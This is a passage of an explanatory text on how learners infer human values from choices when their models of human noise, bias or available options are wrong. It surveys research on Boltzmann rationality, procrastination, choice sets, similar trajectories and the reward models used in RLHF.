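After giving an explanation, the robot sets β to zero for every feature it didn't mention, which assumes that people ignore those features completely. The simulated people were designed to do so, but a real person might not. For example, they may reject a trajectory that stays further from them because it passes dangerously close to the laptop, which the robot didn't mention. The robot would then conclude that they don't mind having hot coffee carried close to them.

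## What happens when people's errors are systematic?

Someone with a bias errs in the same direction each time rather than at random, so more data make a learner's conclusions worse. Suppose A is worth 3 to a person but arrives tomorrow, while B is worth 2 and is available now. With β = 1 and no bias, they pick A 73% of the time. If they halve the value of anything they have to wait for, they choose as if A were worth 1.5 and pick it only 38% of the time.

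Suppose a learner assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 and considers two possibilities, that A is better by 1 or that B is. After ten choices, four of them for A, the learner's odds that B is better are 7.4 to 1. After 100 choices, 38 of them for A, the odds are about 26 billion to 1. No positive β would correct this error, because under Luce's rule the option people choose more often is always the better one.

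As data accumulate, a learner settles on the values whose predicted choices come closest to the person's actual choices. These are the person's values if the learner's model of the noise is right. If the person is biased, the learner instead settles on the values that an unbiased person would need to behave the same way.

### Procrastination that looks like indifference

In a 2017 essay on misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. People often do this with tasks they care about a lot. Suppose doing the work is worth −1 to Alice, the later reward for finishing is worth 3, and she halves the value of everything that isn't happening today. Working today is worth −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 to her, while working tomorrow is worth −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, so she waits. She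 makes the same comparison each day until the last, when her only alternative is not doing the task at all, which is worth 0, so she does it.

Steinhardt and Evans simulated a learner that observed such a person, Alice, day by day and modelled her as choosing optimally apart from softmax noise. After six days of waiting, the learner assigned a very high probability to Alice valuing the finished task less than avoiding the work. A rough calculation shows why. If a day's delay does almost no harm, an unbiased person who cares about the task is nearly indifferent between working today and working tomorrow, so the model predicts that she will wait about half the time. Someone who doesn't care would wait nearly every time. Six days of waiting are therefore about 64 times as likely if Alice doesn't care about the task as if she does.

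When Alice finally did the work, the learner's estimate returned to roughly where it had started. It now explained the whole sequence as the behaviour of a very noisy person, from which it could learn almost nothing. This learner estimated the amount of noise as it went along, so a badly chosen β didn't cause its mistake. A second learner, which allowed that Alice might give too much weight to the present, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

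A shorter deadline would also have helped. With three days instead of nine, Alice would have finished on the third day, while someone who didn't care would still have done nothing. Economists who estimate impatience similarly look for something that changes what a choice leads to later without changing what it is worth today.

False beliefs cause the same kind of problem. If someone walks to a café that has closed, a learner who assumes they knew it was closed may conclude that they like walking. Steinhardt and Evans also give the example of a person who does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner who thinks this person enjoys boring work predicts their actions correctly 99% of the time. A learner who understands the goal but gets a few details wrong could easily predict less accurately, so choosing the model that predicts best may mean choosing the wrong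 values. The error would show up only when circumstances changed, such as when the person took a new shortcut to the goal.

Real behaviour may contain more clues than this, since people who study for an exam study differently from people who enjoy studying. Steinhardt and Evans accept this point but note that richer theories have predicted less accurately than simpler ones before. For example, language models with the tree structure of sentences built in predicted the next word less accurately than models without it.

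Even a model that predicts behaviour perfectly may be wrong about values. Their last example is Bob, a smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed. A theory that Bob values smoking might predict his behaviour in every situation anyone could devise, yet we might still think he is addicted and doesn't value it.

### A reward the person can't see yet

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and measured how well a robot could infer their rewards. In one example, a short-sighted person moves around a five-by-five grid of ice with holes in it and two rewards. The person plans only a few steps ahead, so they head for the nearer reward without considering the farther one. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality expects people to take this path only if the nearer reward isn't much smaller than the farther one. It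 therefore mistakes the person's failure to consider the farther reward for a sign that they don't much want it.

How badly this goes depends on β. Suppose the nearer reward is worth 1 and the farther one 4, and ignore the extra walking. Under the true values, the robot gives the person's choice a probability of about 5% if β is 1, and one in ten trillion if β is 10. If the two rewards were equal, the probability would be 50%. Seeing one such walk therefore multiplies the odds that the rewards are equal, rather than 1 and 4, by the following amounts.

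| β the robot assumes | Shift in the odds towards equal rewards |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 times |
| 1 | 11 times |
| 10 | 5 trillion times |

Chan and colleagues compared a robot that knew the person's bias with one that assumed the Boltzmann model with β = 10. They used small random environments with ten states and two actions. Three states carried rewards, in 64 possible combinations. The robot that assumed the Boltzmann model did much worse than the other, and would have done better by keeping its initial beliefs. The same was true in a driving simulation.

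Each robot's score is its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it ends up giving to the true reward. Lower scores are better. A robot that considers all 64 combinations equally likely scores 4.2. A robot that gives the true reward a probability of one in ten trillion scores 30, so a few confident mistakes are enough to raise a robot's average above 4.2.

This result seems to conflict with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that fitting β helps with some biased people, including short-sighted ones. The fixed β probably explains much of the difference, since a robot with a lower β would be less confident in its wrong conclusions. Ghosal and colleagues also measured how well the robot behaved, which penalises overconfidence less harshly than log loss does, and their robots had estimated β using known rewards. Without that calibration, a robot could equally keep β high and conclude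 that the person dislikes what they missed.

But with a model of the bias, the robot could learn about the farther reward even from a walk towards the nearer one. A fitted β only lets it discount the walk, as the learner discounted the evidence when Alice met her deadline, so it still learns nothing about the farther reward.

The robot doesn't need an exact model of the bias. In many of the simulations, a robot that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong amount did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. A robot that confused two forms of short-sightedness (planning only a few steps ahead and discounting the future too steeply) also did better than the one that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

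### Biases that make inference easier

Chan and colleagues found that biased people can be easier to learn from than perfectly rational ones, contrary to what they had expected. When the robot knew the bias and saw enough steps, every type of bias they tried, except a distorted perception of gains and losses, improved inference at some strength. In the random environments, the robot learned best from people who overestimated their chances of good outcomes to a certain degree.

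The driving simulation shows how this can happen. A driver wants to merge, and the robot has to work out which of four possible rewards the driver is pursuing. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two other cars under all four rewards, so the robot learns almost nothing. Drivers who plan three or five steps ahead instead go off the road to overtake if they care a lot about speed.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Information the robot gains (maximum 1.39) |
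|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 0.004 |

The gain of 0.70 is about what the robot would get from the answer to one yes-or-no question with even odds.

Noise can help because, as we saw earlier, mistakes can reveal the size of a preference. Chan and colleagues prove that in some decisions a rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about which of many possible rewards they have, while a Boltzmann-rational person's exact choice probabilities reveal it completely. Nobody can observe those exact probabilities, so identifying the reward completely would require unlimited data.

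One study suggests that people might even learn to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot. This seems premature, because all the people in the study were simulated, each had one bias, and the robot knew what it was. Real people have several biases at once, and a robot that assumes the wrong one could draw much stronger wrong conclusions from the same informative behaviour.

### Can a small error in the model do a lot of damage?

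Since nobody will ever have a perfect model of people, it matters whether a nearly right model gives nearly right values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one theorem showing that it can and another showing that it may not.

They describe the reward by a list of numbers, like the weights that commuters place on minutes and dollars. The learner picks the numbers that make the observed actions most probable, and its error is the squared distance between those numbers and the true ones. To measure the error in the model of the person, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

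divergence = sum over all actions of p × log(p / q)

where p is the true probability of an action and q is the probability under the model. It is zero when the two agree everywhere.

The pessimistic theorem applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. Take any model, any set of observed actions and any positive limit on the divergence, however small. There is then some possible person who:

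- stays within that limit in every state and under every reward;
- has each observed action as their most likely one in its state;
- leads the learner to an error of more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards.

Their example uses actions between 0 and 1 and a single reward number, also between 0 and 1. People with a number near 0 like low actions, and people with a number near 1 like high ones. Suppose the learner sees one action, 0.9, and concludes that the person's number is close to 1. The number is actually close to 0, but the person is a billion times more likely to choose an action within a tiny interval around 0.9 than the model predicts. This makes 0.9 their most likely action. But if the interval is a trillionth wide, it accounts for fewer than one in a thousand of their actions, so the model still describes them almost perfectly.

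The example works only because the learner happened to see an action that this person hardly ever takes, and because the quirk sits exactly where the data are. Hong and colleagues argue that this is unlikely in practice, and their second theorem excludes it. Its main condition is that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward numbers, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. This must hold for both the person and the model. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely as a reward rises, it can't become more likely again as the reward rises further. Then

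average squared error ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

where the first average is over the data the person might produce and the second is over the states they visit, under their true reward.

Suppose the learner observes the person who halves the value of delayed options. The learner knows that B is worth 2 now and that A, which arrives tomorrow, is worth between 0 and 4. A's true value is 3, but with plenty of data the learner infers 1.5. The table compares this person with someone who takes only 10% off delayed options.

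| Person takes off | Value the learner infers | Squared error | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.25 | 21 |

The theorem gives a useful guarantee for the mild bias but none for the strong one, where the squared error couldn't exceed 9 anyway. Because the theorem limits the squared error, cutting the model's divergence to a quarter only halves the limit on the error itself.

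Hong and colleagues apply the theorem to two biases, mistaken beliefs about how the world works and discounting the future too steeply. In both cases the divergence is at most proportional to the size of the bias, but the constant of proportionality can be very large. If there are four actions and rewards of at most 1, and the learner assumes that people discount the future by 1% per step when the person actually discounts it by 10%, the upper limit on the divergence is 720. By comparison, the divergence cannot exceed 6.9 for any model that gives every action a probability of at least one in a thousand.

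In their experiments on small grids and in a game of landing a spacecraft, the reward error grew steadily with the divergence, with no sudden jumps, which is much better than these limits suggest. They also trained a model to imitate landings by ten people, who tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. As the learner's assumptions moved gradually from near-optimal play to this imitation, the learner's estimate of where the person wanted to land improved.

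This result is encouraging, but the test was not a hard one. The unknown reward was a single number, and the learner's model moved straight towards the truth in every respect at once. Researchers usually correct one bias at a time, and if two biases cancel out, correcting just one makes the inferred values less accurate. Hong and colleagues warn that a learner might rely on their guarantee when its conditions don't hold, and make serious errors without detecting them.

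### Which mistakes does each model tolerate?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask a stricter question. They describe people by a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state, and treat a model of human behaviour as a function that turns a reward into a policy. Suppose the learner assumes the function f but the person actually follows g. With unlimited data, the learner finds a reward that would produce the observed policy if f were true:

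f(inferred reward) = g(true reward)

They call f *robust* to g if this inferred reward is always equivalent to the true one. To rule out degenerate cases, f must also differ from g, be able to produce every policy that g produces, and lead to a reward equivalent to the true one when f is the correct model.

The analysis uses two standards for whether an inferred reward is equivalent to the true one. The weaker standard requires both rewards to have the same best policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The analysis covers three models of behaviour: people always act optimally, they are Boltzmann-rational at each step, or they maximise reward plus an entropy bonus at each step (maximum causal entropy).

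| Learner's model | Mistakes that leave the best policies right | Mistakes that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any in which people take every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

The Boltzmann entry under the weaker standard gives an exact boundary between noise and bias. If people make errors at a constant rate, for example, the Boltzmann learner still finds the best action, because people choose it most often. A short-sighted person who usually walks to the smaller reward falls on the bias side, as does Alice. The result supports using the Boltzmann model when people's errors are messy but mostly cancel out.

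Under the stronger standard, β is the only part of the model that can be wrong, and it may even differ from one reward to another. This standard matters when a machine can't take the best option and has to choose among imperfect ones. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the matching result for maximum causal entropy, where only the weight on entropy can be wrong, though it can be wrong in any way.

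None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate, even under the weaker standard. Suppose someone who values a reward half as much for each day of delay waits a day for a reward of 5 instead of taking 2 now, because half of 5 is 2.5. A learner who assumes that people discount by only 10% a day, and who correctly infers the size of the preference, will conclude that the delayed reward is worth 2.5/0.9, or about 2.8. If it then chooses for this person using their real discount rate, it will take the 2, since half of 2.8 is only 1.4.

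Skalse and Abate prove that for any two different discount rates, some reward leads to an error like this, unless actions don't affect what happens next. The same holds if the learner is wrong about the effects of actions. They find the discounting result surprising because researchers often choose the rate somewhat arbitrarily. The result covers any model in which behaviour stays the same when the reward changes without changing how it ranks policies, and they expect this to include most natural models.

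Under these theorems, an inferred reward is either equivalent to the true one or not, so a learner that is almost right counts as a failure. Skalse and Abate note that a small error in the discount rate will presumably lead to similar policies, and the second theorem by Hong and colleagues suggests the same. The theorems also place no restrictions on the reward, and the negative results can disappear if the learner knows more about it. If only one transition earns a reward, for example, the discount rate doesn't affect which policy is best. With any of the three models, though, even a learner that has both the model of the person and the discount rate right isn't guaranteed to find the best policy in a new environment where actions have different effects.

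### Learning the bias from data

One remedy is to model a specific bias, as the second learner did for Alice. This works if the learner picks the right bias. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work. A learner that instead assumed a weakness for short-term pleasures might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

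Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias without specifying it in advance. They trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans, taking a map and a reward as input and producing a policy. To infer an unknown reward, they searched for the one that made the network behave like the person. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that this can't work without assumptions, so they tried two different ones. In the first version, they gave the learner 7,000 tasks with known rewards before it had to infer any. In the second, they gave it no known rewards, but started its network as an optimal planner and then adjusted the network along with the reward estimates.

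They tested both on simulated people in 14-by-14 grids. Some planned optimally, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. They simulated each type with and without Boltzmann noise. The table gives the share of the maximum reward that the learner could earn by acting on what it had inferred, averaged over the six types.

| Learner | People without noise | People with noise |
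|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, assumes near-optimal choices | 96% | 48% |
| Network, assumes optimal choices | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann choices | 75% | 85% |
| Network, learns the bias from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network, learns the bias and rewards together | 87% | 86% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the bias is much smaller than the loss from using a network that plans imperfectly. That is true for people without noise, for whom the exact planner did best even though it knew nothing about their biases. They suggest this is because a biased person who eventually reaches the best square still shows the learner where it is. For people with noise, the table supports learning the bias more strongly than their conclusion does. The largest gains came with noisy people who were prone to temptation, for whom learning from known rewards raised the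 score from about 76% to 99%.

The second version depends heavily on its assumption. When the network didn't start as an optimal planner, the score fell to about 3%. The learner then couldn't distinguish someone who pursues a reward from someone who avoids its opposite, as the theorem implies.

Applying this to people would be harder. In each experiment, the learner saw 8,000 complete policies, all produced by the same way of planning. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks. Learning from known rewards also requires people to pursue assigned goals, as in the experiment by Ghosal and colleagues.

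### Habits

Boltzmann models usually treat each error as independent of the last. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) give the example of a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the best, but the person has taken route A four days in a row. Most of us would predict route A on the fifth day. If the learner knows how good each route is, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B, because the person's earlier choices don't affect its prediction.

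Their alternative applies the Boltzmann rule to whole policies instead of trajectories:

probability of a policy ∝ exp(β × its expected total reward)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The person has some fixed policy, which is more likely to be a good one than a bad one, and every action gives the learner information about which it is. The learner also needs a starting assumption about how much people mix their actions. With the setting used in most of the experiments, and three equally good routes, the chance that the person takes route A rises from 33% to 91% after four days of route A.

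Laidlaw and Dragan tested the model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The ordinary Boltzmann model predicted people's moves no better than random guessing in all three kitchens. The new model did nearly as well as one trained on recordings of other people playing, even though it had less than three minutes of play in which to adapt to each player. It also produced better simulated partners than the Boltzmann model did. But partners that could remember the player's earlier actions did no better than those that couldn't, so adapting to habits may not explain the improvement.

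The learner knew the reward in all these tests. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to infer rewards better too, because they think a model that can't explain behaviour when the reward is known can't recover the reward from behaviour. This goes too far, since Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that a model can predict choices badly and still find the best action. But there is good reason to expect some improvement. If the person settled on a route once, their choices on the second, third and fourth days reveal little more than the first did, yet an ordinary Boltzmann learner counts each day as new evidence that route A is better. A learner that allows for habits should be less overconfident.

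It would also introduce a new ambiguity, because when the reward is unknown, four days on route A could mean that the person has a habit or that they like the view. And since the model still assigns higher probability to better policies, a bias that most people share would skew its inferences in the same direction as before.

### Comparing decisions instead of rewards

Sometimes what looks like a bias is a mistake by the learner about what the person is judging. Developers often train robots by showing people two short clips of behaviour and asking which is better. The usual model applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the total reward in each clip. Knox and co-authors proposed an alternative in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (2022), in which people compare how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. In an environment without chance events, this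 shortfall, or *regret*, is

regret = best total reward available at the start − (reward during the clip + best total reward available at the end)

Suppose a robot starts six steps from a door and gets a reward of −1 for each step. In one clip it takes three steps towards the door, and in the other it takes three steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −3, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each half the time. Regret here is the number of steps a clip adds to the shortest route to the door, which is (3 + 3) − 6 = 0 for the first clip and (3 + 9) − 6 = 6 for the second. At β = 1, the regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip 99.8% of the time, which is surely closer to what they would do.

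A learner that applied the usual model to these answers would have to explain them through the rewards. It would infer a reward of 0 for each step towards the door and −2 for each step away. A robot with those rewards would still walk to the door, but the length of the walk wouldn't affect its total reward, so it would have no reason to use a shortcut if somebody opened one.

Knox and co-authors prove that a learner can recover a reward equivalent to the true one from unlimited comparisons that follow the regret model, and that the usual model can't guarantee this in several kinds of task. They also find that the regret model predicts real people's preferences better, and that rewards inferred with it lead to behaviour closer to what people wanted.

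The regret model keeps the usual model's logistic noise and changes only what the noise is added to. It also assumes a kind of rationality, because people can judge regret correctly only if they know the best action from each position. Someone who overlooks the farther reward on the ice would see no regret in a clip where the agent walks past it. The regret model is also harder to use, since the learner must compute the best behaviour for every reward function it considers.

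## What happens when the learner mistakes the options people chose among?

Luce's rule divides an option's strength by the total strength of all the available options, so a learner can't tell how probable a choice was without knowing what else the person could have picked. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shop that sells an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheaper, duller pack with more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes they saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging.

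Suppose β = 1 and the robot initially considers two kinds of shopper equally likely. A thrifty shopper values the dull pack at 3, the flashy pack at 1 and buying nothing at 0. A shopper who likes flashy packaging values the flashy pack at 3, the dull pack at 1 and buying nothing at 0. The purchase then has the following effect.

| What the shopper noticed | Thrifty shopper buys the flashy pack | Flash-lover buys it | Probability that the buyer is a flash-lover |
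|---|---|---|---|
| Both packs | 11% | 84% | 88% |
| Only the flashy pack | 73% | 95% | 57% |

The purchase is strong evidence if the shopper passed over a pack that a thrifty person would have preferred, and weak evidence if the shopper didn't know about that pack.

More data make the mistake worse. Suppose a shopper who never notices the dull pack visits ten times, buys the flashy pack seven times and leaves with nothing three times. If the learner knows what the shopper noticed, it will conclude, at odds of 29 to 1, that the shopper is thrifty, because someone who loves flashy packaging would rarely leave without the pack. If it assumes the shopper saw both packs, it will conclude, at odds of 1.2 million to 1, that the shopper loves flashy packaging.

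### Five kinds of mismatch

Freedman and her co-authors classify these mistakes by whether the robot's assumed menu leaves out options the person had, adds options they didn't have, or does both, and by whether the person could pick the best option from the two menus combined. They set aside cases where the person picks something not on the robot's menu, because the robot could then detect its mistake and fall back on some safe behaviour.

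They tested the five possible combinations on four simulated 20-by-20 grids with patches of lava and a goal in one corner. The reward depended on reaching the goal, touching lava and the number of steps. For each combination, they drew 24 pairs of menus at random from the routes that would be best under some reward. A simulated person demonstrated the best route on their own menu. The robot then applied the Boltzmann rule to the menu it assumed the person had, to infer how much the person minded lava and extra steps. Regret here is the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's menu, so it is negative if the mistake helped.

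| The robot's menu | Could the person pick the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves options out | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options | No | 0.23 |
| Does both | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every combination, so the mistake often made no difference to how well the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very large regret, the worst being 24.7, when reaching the goal was worth only 2. In one example, the person had only two routes, both long and both through lava, and chose the slightly better one. Among the routes the robot assumed were available, that one was the longest and crossed the most lava, so the robot inferred that the person liked lava and long walks, when in fact they disliked both.

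The first two rows mirror each other. If the person would pick the same route from either menu, swapping the menus turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that average regret is therefore zero when each mistake is as likely as its reverse. Real mistakes probably don't balance like this, because people often overlook options that a designer can see.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should assume too many options rather than too few. Adding options helped slightly in the second row, and a complete reversal can't happen if the robot's menu includes everything on the person's, since the person must then have passed over something worse. But the improvement of 0.04 has a standard error of about 0.10, so it could easily be chance. The one test based on a realistic human bias also counts against this advice. The person considered only routes that ended at the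 goal, while the robot's menu also included a route that stopped elsewhere and avoided the lava. That extra route led to a regret of 0.67. A large assumed menu also makes the robot less likely to discover its mistake, because the person is less likely to pick something outside that menu.

### Too many options or too few?

Economists give almost the opposite advice. *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity* (Crawford, Griffith and Iaria, 2020) explains that adding options people didn't have biases a logit model's estimates, while leaving out options they did have doesn't necessarily bias them.

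If someone with β = 1 chooses from the menu with values of 2, 1 and 0 but never notices the best option, they will pick the second-best 73% of the time and the worst 27%. A learner who compares only those two will correctly infer a gap of 1 between their values. A learner who assumes the person considered all three will conclude that the best option has the lowest value, because the person never picks it. If the person does notice all three, the learner can still infer the right gap between the lower two by ignoring every occasion when the person picked the best one. By IIA, the odds between the other two are 2.72 to 1 on the remaining occasions.

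Crawford and colleagues measured the bias by simulating 1,000 people who each made ten choices from up to five options. Everyone gave one feature of the options a weight of 2. When 30% of people were missing one option at random, a learner who assumed everyone had all five estimated the weight at about 1.5. When those 30% had only two options, the estimate fell to 0.86. Allowing tastes to vary between people raised the estimate to 1.5, but the learner then inferred large differences in taste among people whose tastes were identical.

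The robot experiments fit this advice better than Freedman and colleagues' own. Both rows with substantial regret involve added options, and leaving options out did little harm by itself. However, a robot with only one demonstration can't discard choices as an economist can, and the economists' argument depends on IIA.

Leaving options out is also safe only if the learner picks the smaller menu in a way that doesn't depend on which of its options the person chose. Using everything a person has bought as their menu fails this condition. If someone buys A and then B, the learner assumes a menu of A and B on both occasions and compares the sequence AB with AA, BA and BB. But if the person had bought A twice, the learner would have assumed a menu of A alone, and likewise for B, so the learner should compare AB only with BA. The survey made this mistake, and *Correction for Craword, Griffith and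 Iaria (2021)* (Crawford, Griffith and Iaria, 2022) corrects it.

The corrected estimates for chocolate bars, which cost 58 pence on average, show how much the assumed set of options can matter. If we assume buyers considered every bar, a typical increase in advertising (one standard deviation) made a bar worth 52.5 pence more to them. If we assume they considered only bars they had bought in the past year, the figure is 25.9 pence. Advertising can make people notice a bar as well as want it, and a learner who assumes that everyone notices every bar will attribute both effects to wanting.

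Guevara (2026), in *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set*, proves that past choices can replace the menu if the menu, the options' features and the person's tastes stay the same and the number of past choices grows without limit. This is less useful than it sounds, because someone who follows Luce's rule will eventually choose everything on their menu, so their past choices will include all of it. The more practical finding is that as few as five past choices seemed to be enough in simulations. The method failed when features such as prices changed between choices.

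### When the menu is hidden

Economists call the options a person actually evaluates their consideration set. If it contains only one option, the choice reveals nothing about what the person values. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, assume only that everyone considers at least a minimum number of options. If there are five options and everyone considers at least three, nobody misses more than two, so each person's choice must be among their top three. This assumption usually gives a range of possible preferences instead of a single estimate.

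Barseghyan and colleagues applied the method to car insurance, where households choose a deductible, the part of a claim they pay themselves. Choosing a low deductible at a high price looks like extreme caution if the household considered every alternative. They found that low levels of risk aversion could explain the data if households differed in which deductibles they considered, and that more than three in four households must have overlooked or lacked some of the deductibles. That figure depends on using expected utility theory to explain the choices. A model with more random error might attribute some of them to noise.

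Sometimes providers limit which options people can choose. Agarwal and Somaini (2022), in *Demand Analysis under Latent Choice Constraints*, found that kidney dialysis centres are less likely to accept new patients when they have more patients than usual, and that patients then travel further. A learner who assumed that every centre was available might conclude that these patients didn't mind the journey. To separate preferences from hidden restrictions, Agarwal and Somaini need one source of variation that affects what patients want and another that affects which centres will take them.

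Estimates can change a great deal when researchers stop assuming they know the menus. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) estimates what each brand's market share would be if shoppers considered every brand. In one market, its estimate for one brand is 17% when it treats the menus as known and 50% when it treats them as hidden.

A learner that knows every menu can still go wrong if people's tastes affect which menu they see. In an example from *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (Wang, 2026), half the users of a food-delivery app prefer a sushi restaurant called Aki and half prefer a pizzeria. The app adds an expensive sushi restaurant that nobody orders from, and shows it to 90% of the sushi lovers but only 10% of the pizza lovers. Aki then gets 90% of the orders placed by people who see the expensive restaurant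 and 10% of the orders placed by people who don't. Every user would have ordered the same meal from either menu, but the difference looks like a large decoy effect.

Wang proves that rational people with different tastes could produce any pattern of choices if menus depend on tastes in this way. Decoy experiments avoid the problem when the experimenter assigns menus at random, but sales records don't. Knowing how often the app shows each menu helps. In the example, that is enough to establish that between 45% and 50% of all users would choose Aki if everyone saw the expensive restaurant.

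For some purposes, a learner doesn't need to know which options people considered. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (Bhattacharya and Martin, 2026) proves that economists can calculate how much money would compensate people for a price change without this information, as long as each person considers the same options before and after. A price rise affects neither someone who never notices the product nor someone who dislikes it too much to buy it. If people stop considering products as prices rise, economists can still calculate limits on the compensation. But a robot that does the shopping has to distinguish these two people, because it should bring the dull pack of peanuts to a person who overlooked it and not to a person who dislikes it.

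### Routes that are nearly the same

When the options are trajectories, the learner can have the right set of options and still miscount them. A person can walk around a table or move an arm in infinitely many slightly different ways, and the Boltzmann rule treats each as a separate option, as it does with the red and blue buses.

At the fork with one route on the left and ten equally good ones on the right, counting this way gave the left only a 1 in 11 chance. It also distorts what a learner infers. With β = 1, a learner might be comparing whether the person prefers one side by 1 or has no preference. If there is one route on each side, going left multiplies the odds of a preference for the left by 1.46. If there are ten routes on the right, it multiplies them by 2.35, because the person seems to have turned down ten alternatives. Going right then multiplies the odds of a preference for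 the right by only 1.06, so it is almost no evidence of that preference.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, correct for this by dividing each trajectory's strength by how crowded its surroundings are. In their LESS model (Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections),

probability of A ∝ exp(β × value of A) / (sum of A's similarity to every trajectory on the menu)

For a continuous range of trajectories, the sum becomes an integral. If the ten routes on the right are treated as identical to one another and completely unlike the left one, each has a total similarity of 10 and the left route has 1. The ten together then count as much as a single route, and the left route's probability returns to 50%.

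The robot's designer has to decide what makes trajectories similar. Bobu and colleagues describe each trajectory by a list of features, such as its length or its distance from an obstacle, and set

similarity = exp(−distance² / (2σ²)) / (σ√(2π))

where distance is the gap between two trajectories' features and σ controls how quickly similarity fades. If σ is tiny, each trajectory resembles only itself, and if σ is huge, all trajectories resemble each other equally. Exact duplicates aside, every trajectory is then equally crowded in both cases and LESS becomes the Boltzmann rule again.

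Bobu and colleagues set σ automatically to the value that best describes the spread of a sample of trajectories. Their published formula doesn't work as written because it includes each trajectory's similarity to itself. That term grows without limit as σ shrinks, so the best-fitting σ is always zero. The usual remedy is to leave it out. Even then, σ depends on the trajectories and not on which ones people see as alike.

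The choice of features matters at least as much. If the designer lists only length and distance from the obstacle, a route on the left and its mirror image on the right have identical features. LESS would then treat the left route as another copy of the routes on the right, and the correction would disappear.

Bobu and colleagues tested the model on 80 people recruited online, excluding three who failed an attention check. One group chose between a left and a right route of equal length, and 47.5% went left. Another group of 37 also saw two more routes on the right, and 41% went left. For this second group, the Boltzmann rule predicted 23% and LESS predicted 47.5%. The observed share differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction.

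With so few people, the true figure could be anywhere from about 25% to 57%, so the result is also consistent with a much weaker correction than LESS makes. The study also didn't test the similarity formula, because Bobu and colleagues assumed that the right-hand routes were three times as crowded as the left one. Since different people saw the two menus, a mixture of tastes could explain the result, as it could with the train lovers and bus lovers.

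In simulations, a robot learned a person's preferences about staying near two objects from 1,200 sets of demonstrations generated by LESS and 1,200 generated by the Boltzmann rule. In both cases, it inferred the true reward more accurately when it assumed the model that had generated the demonstrations. On the LESS demonstrations, it also did better assuming LESS than assuming the Boltzmann rule when it didn't know about two features that affected similarity but not reward. These results show that assuming the right model helps, but only the study with people gives evidence about which model describes people better.

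Finally, 12 people guided a robot arm with seven joints as it carried a coffee mug, keeping the mug close to the table, away from a laptop, or away from their own body. A robot can't list every movement such an arm could make, so it must compare each demonstration with a sample of possible movements. Bobu and colleagues drew ten samples of each size, from 10 to 1,000 trajectories, and measured how much the robot's conclusions varied between them.

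With one demonstration of the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent conclusions than the Boltzmann rule for samples of up to 100 trajectories, but the two did not clearly differ for samples of 300 or more. The table task showed a similar trend, but when the task was to avoid the person's body, the two differed only at 1,000. When the robot combined all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann rule was more consistent. Bobu and colleagues think this is because a few demonstrations in uncrowded areas dominate the Boltzmann robot's conclusions whichever sample it uses. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so a robot could score well on this test by making the same mistake every time.

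## What does the assumption do to language models trained on human comparisons?

The usual way to train a language model on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person, the judge, picks the better one. Once developers have many such choices, they train a reward model, a neural network that reads an answer and gives it a single number. This training minimises the following loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

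loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of chosen answer − reward of rejected answer))))

The expression inside the logarithm is the Bradley–Terry probability of the judge's choice with β = 1, so the loss is low when the rewards make the judges' choices probable. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer's reward is 1 higher than the other answer's, and 1.31 if it is 1 lower.

The developers then train the language model to write answers with high rewards, but penalise it for drifting away from how it wrote before. They maximise

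average reward − τ × divergence from the original model

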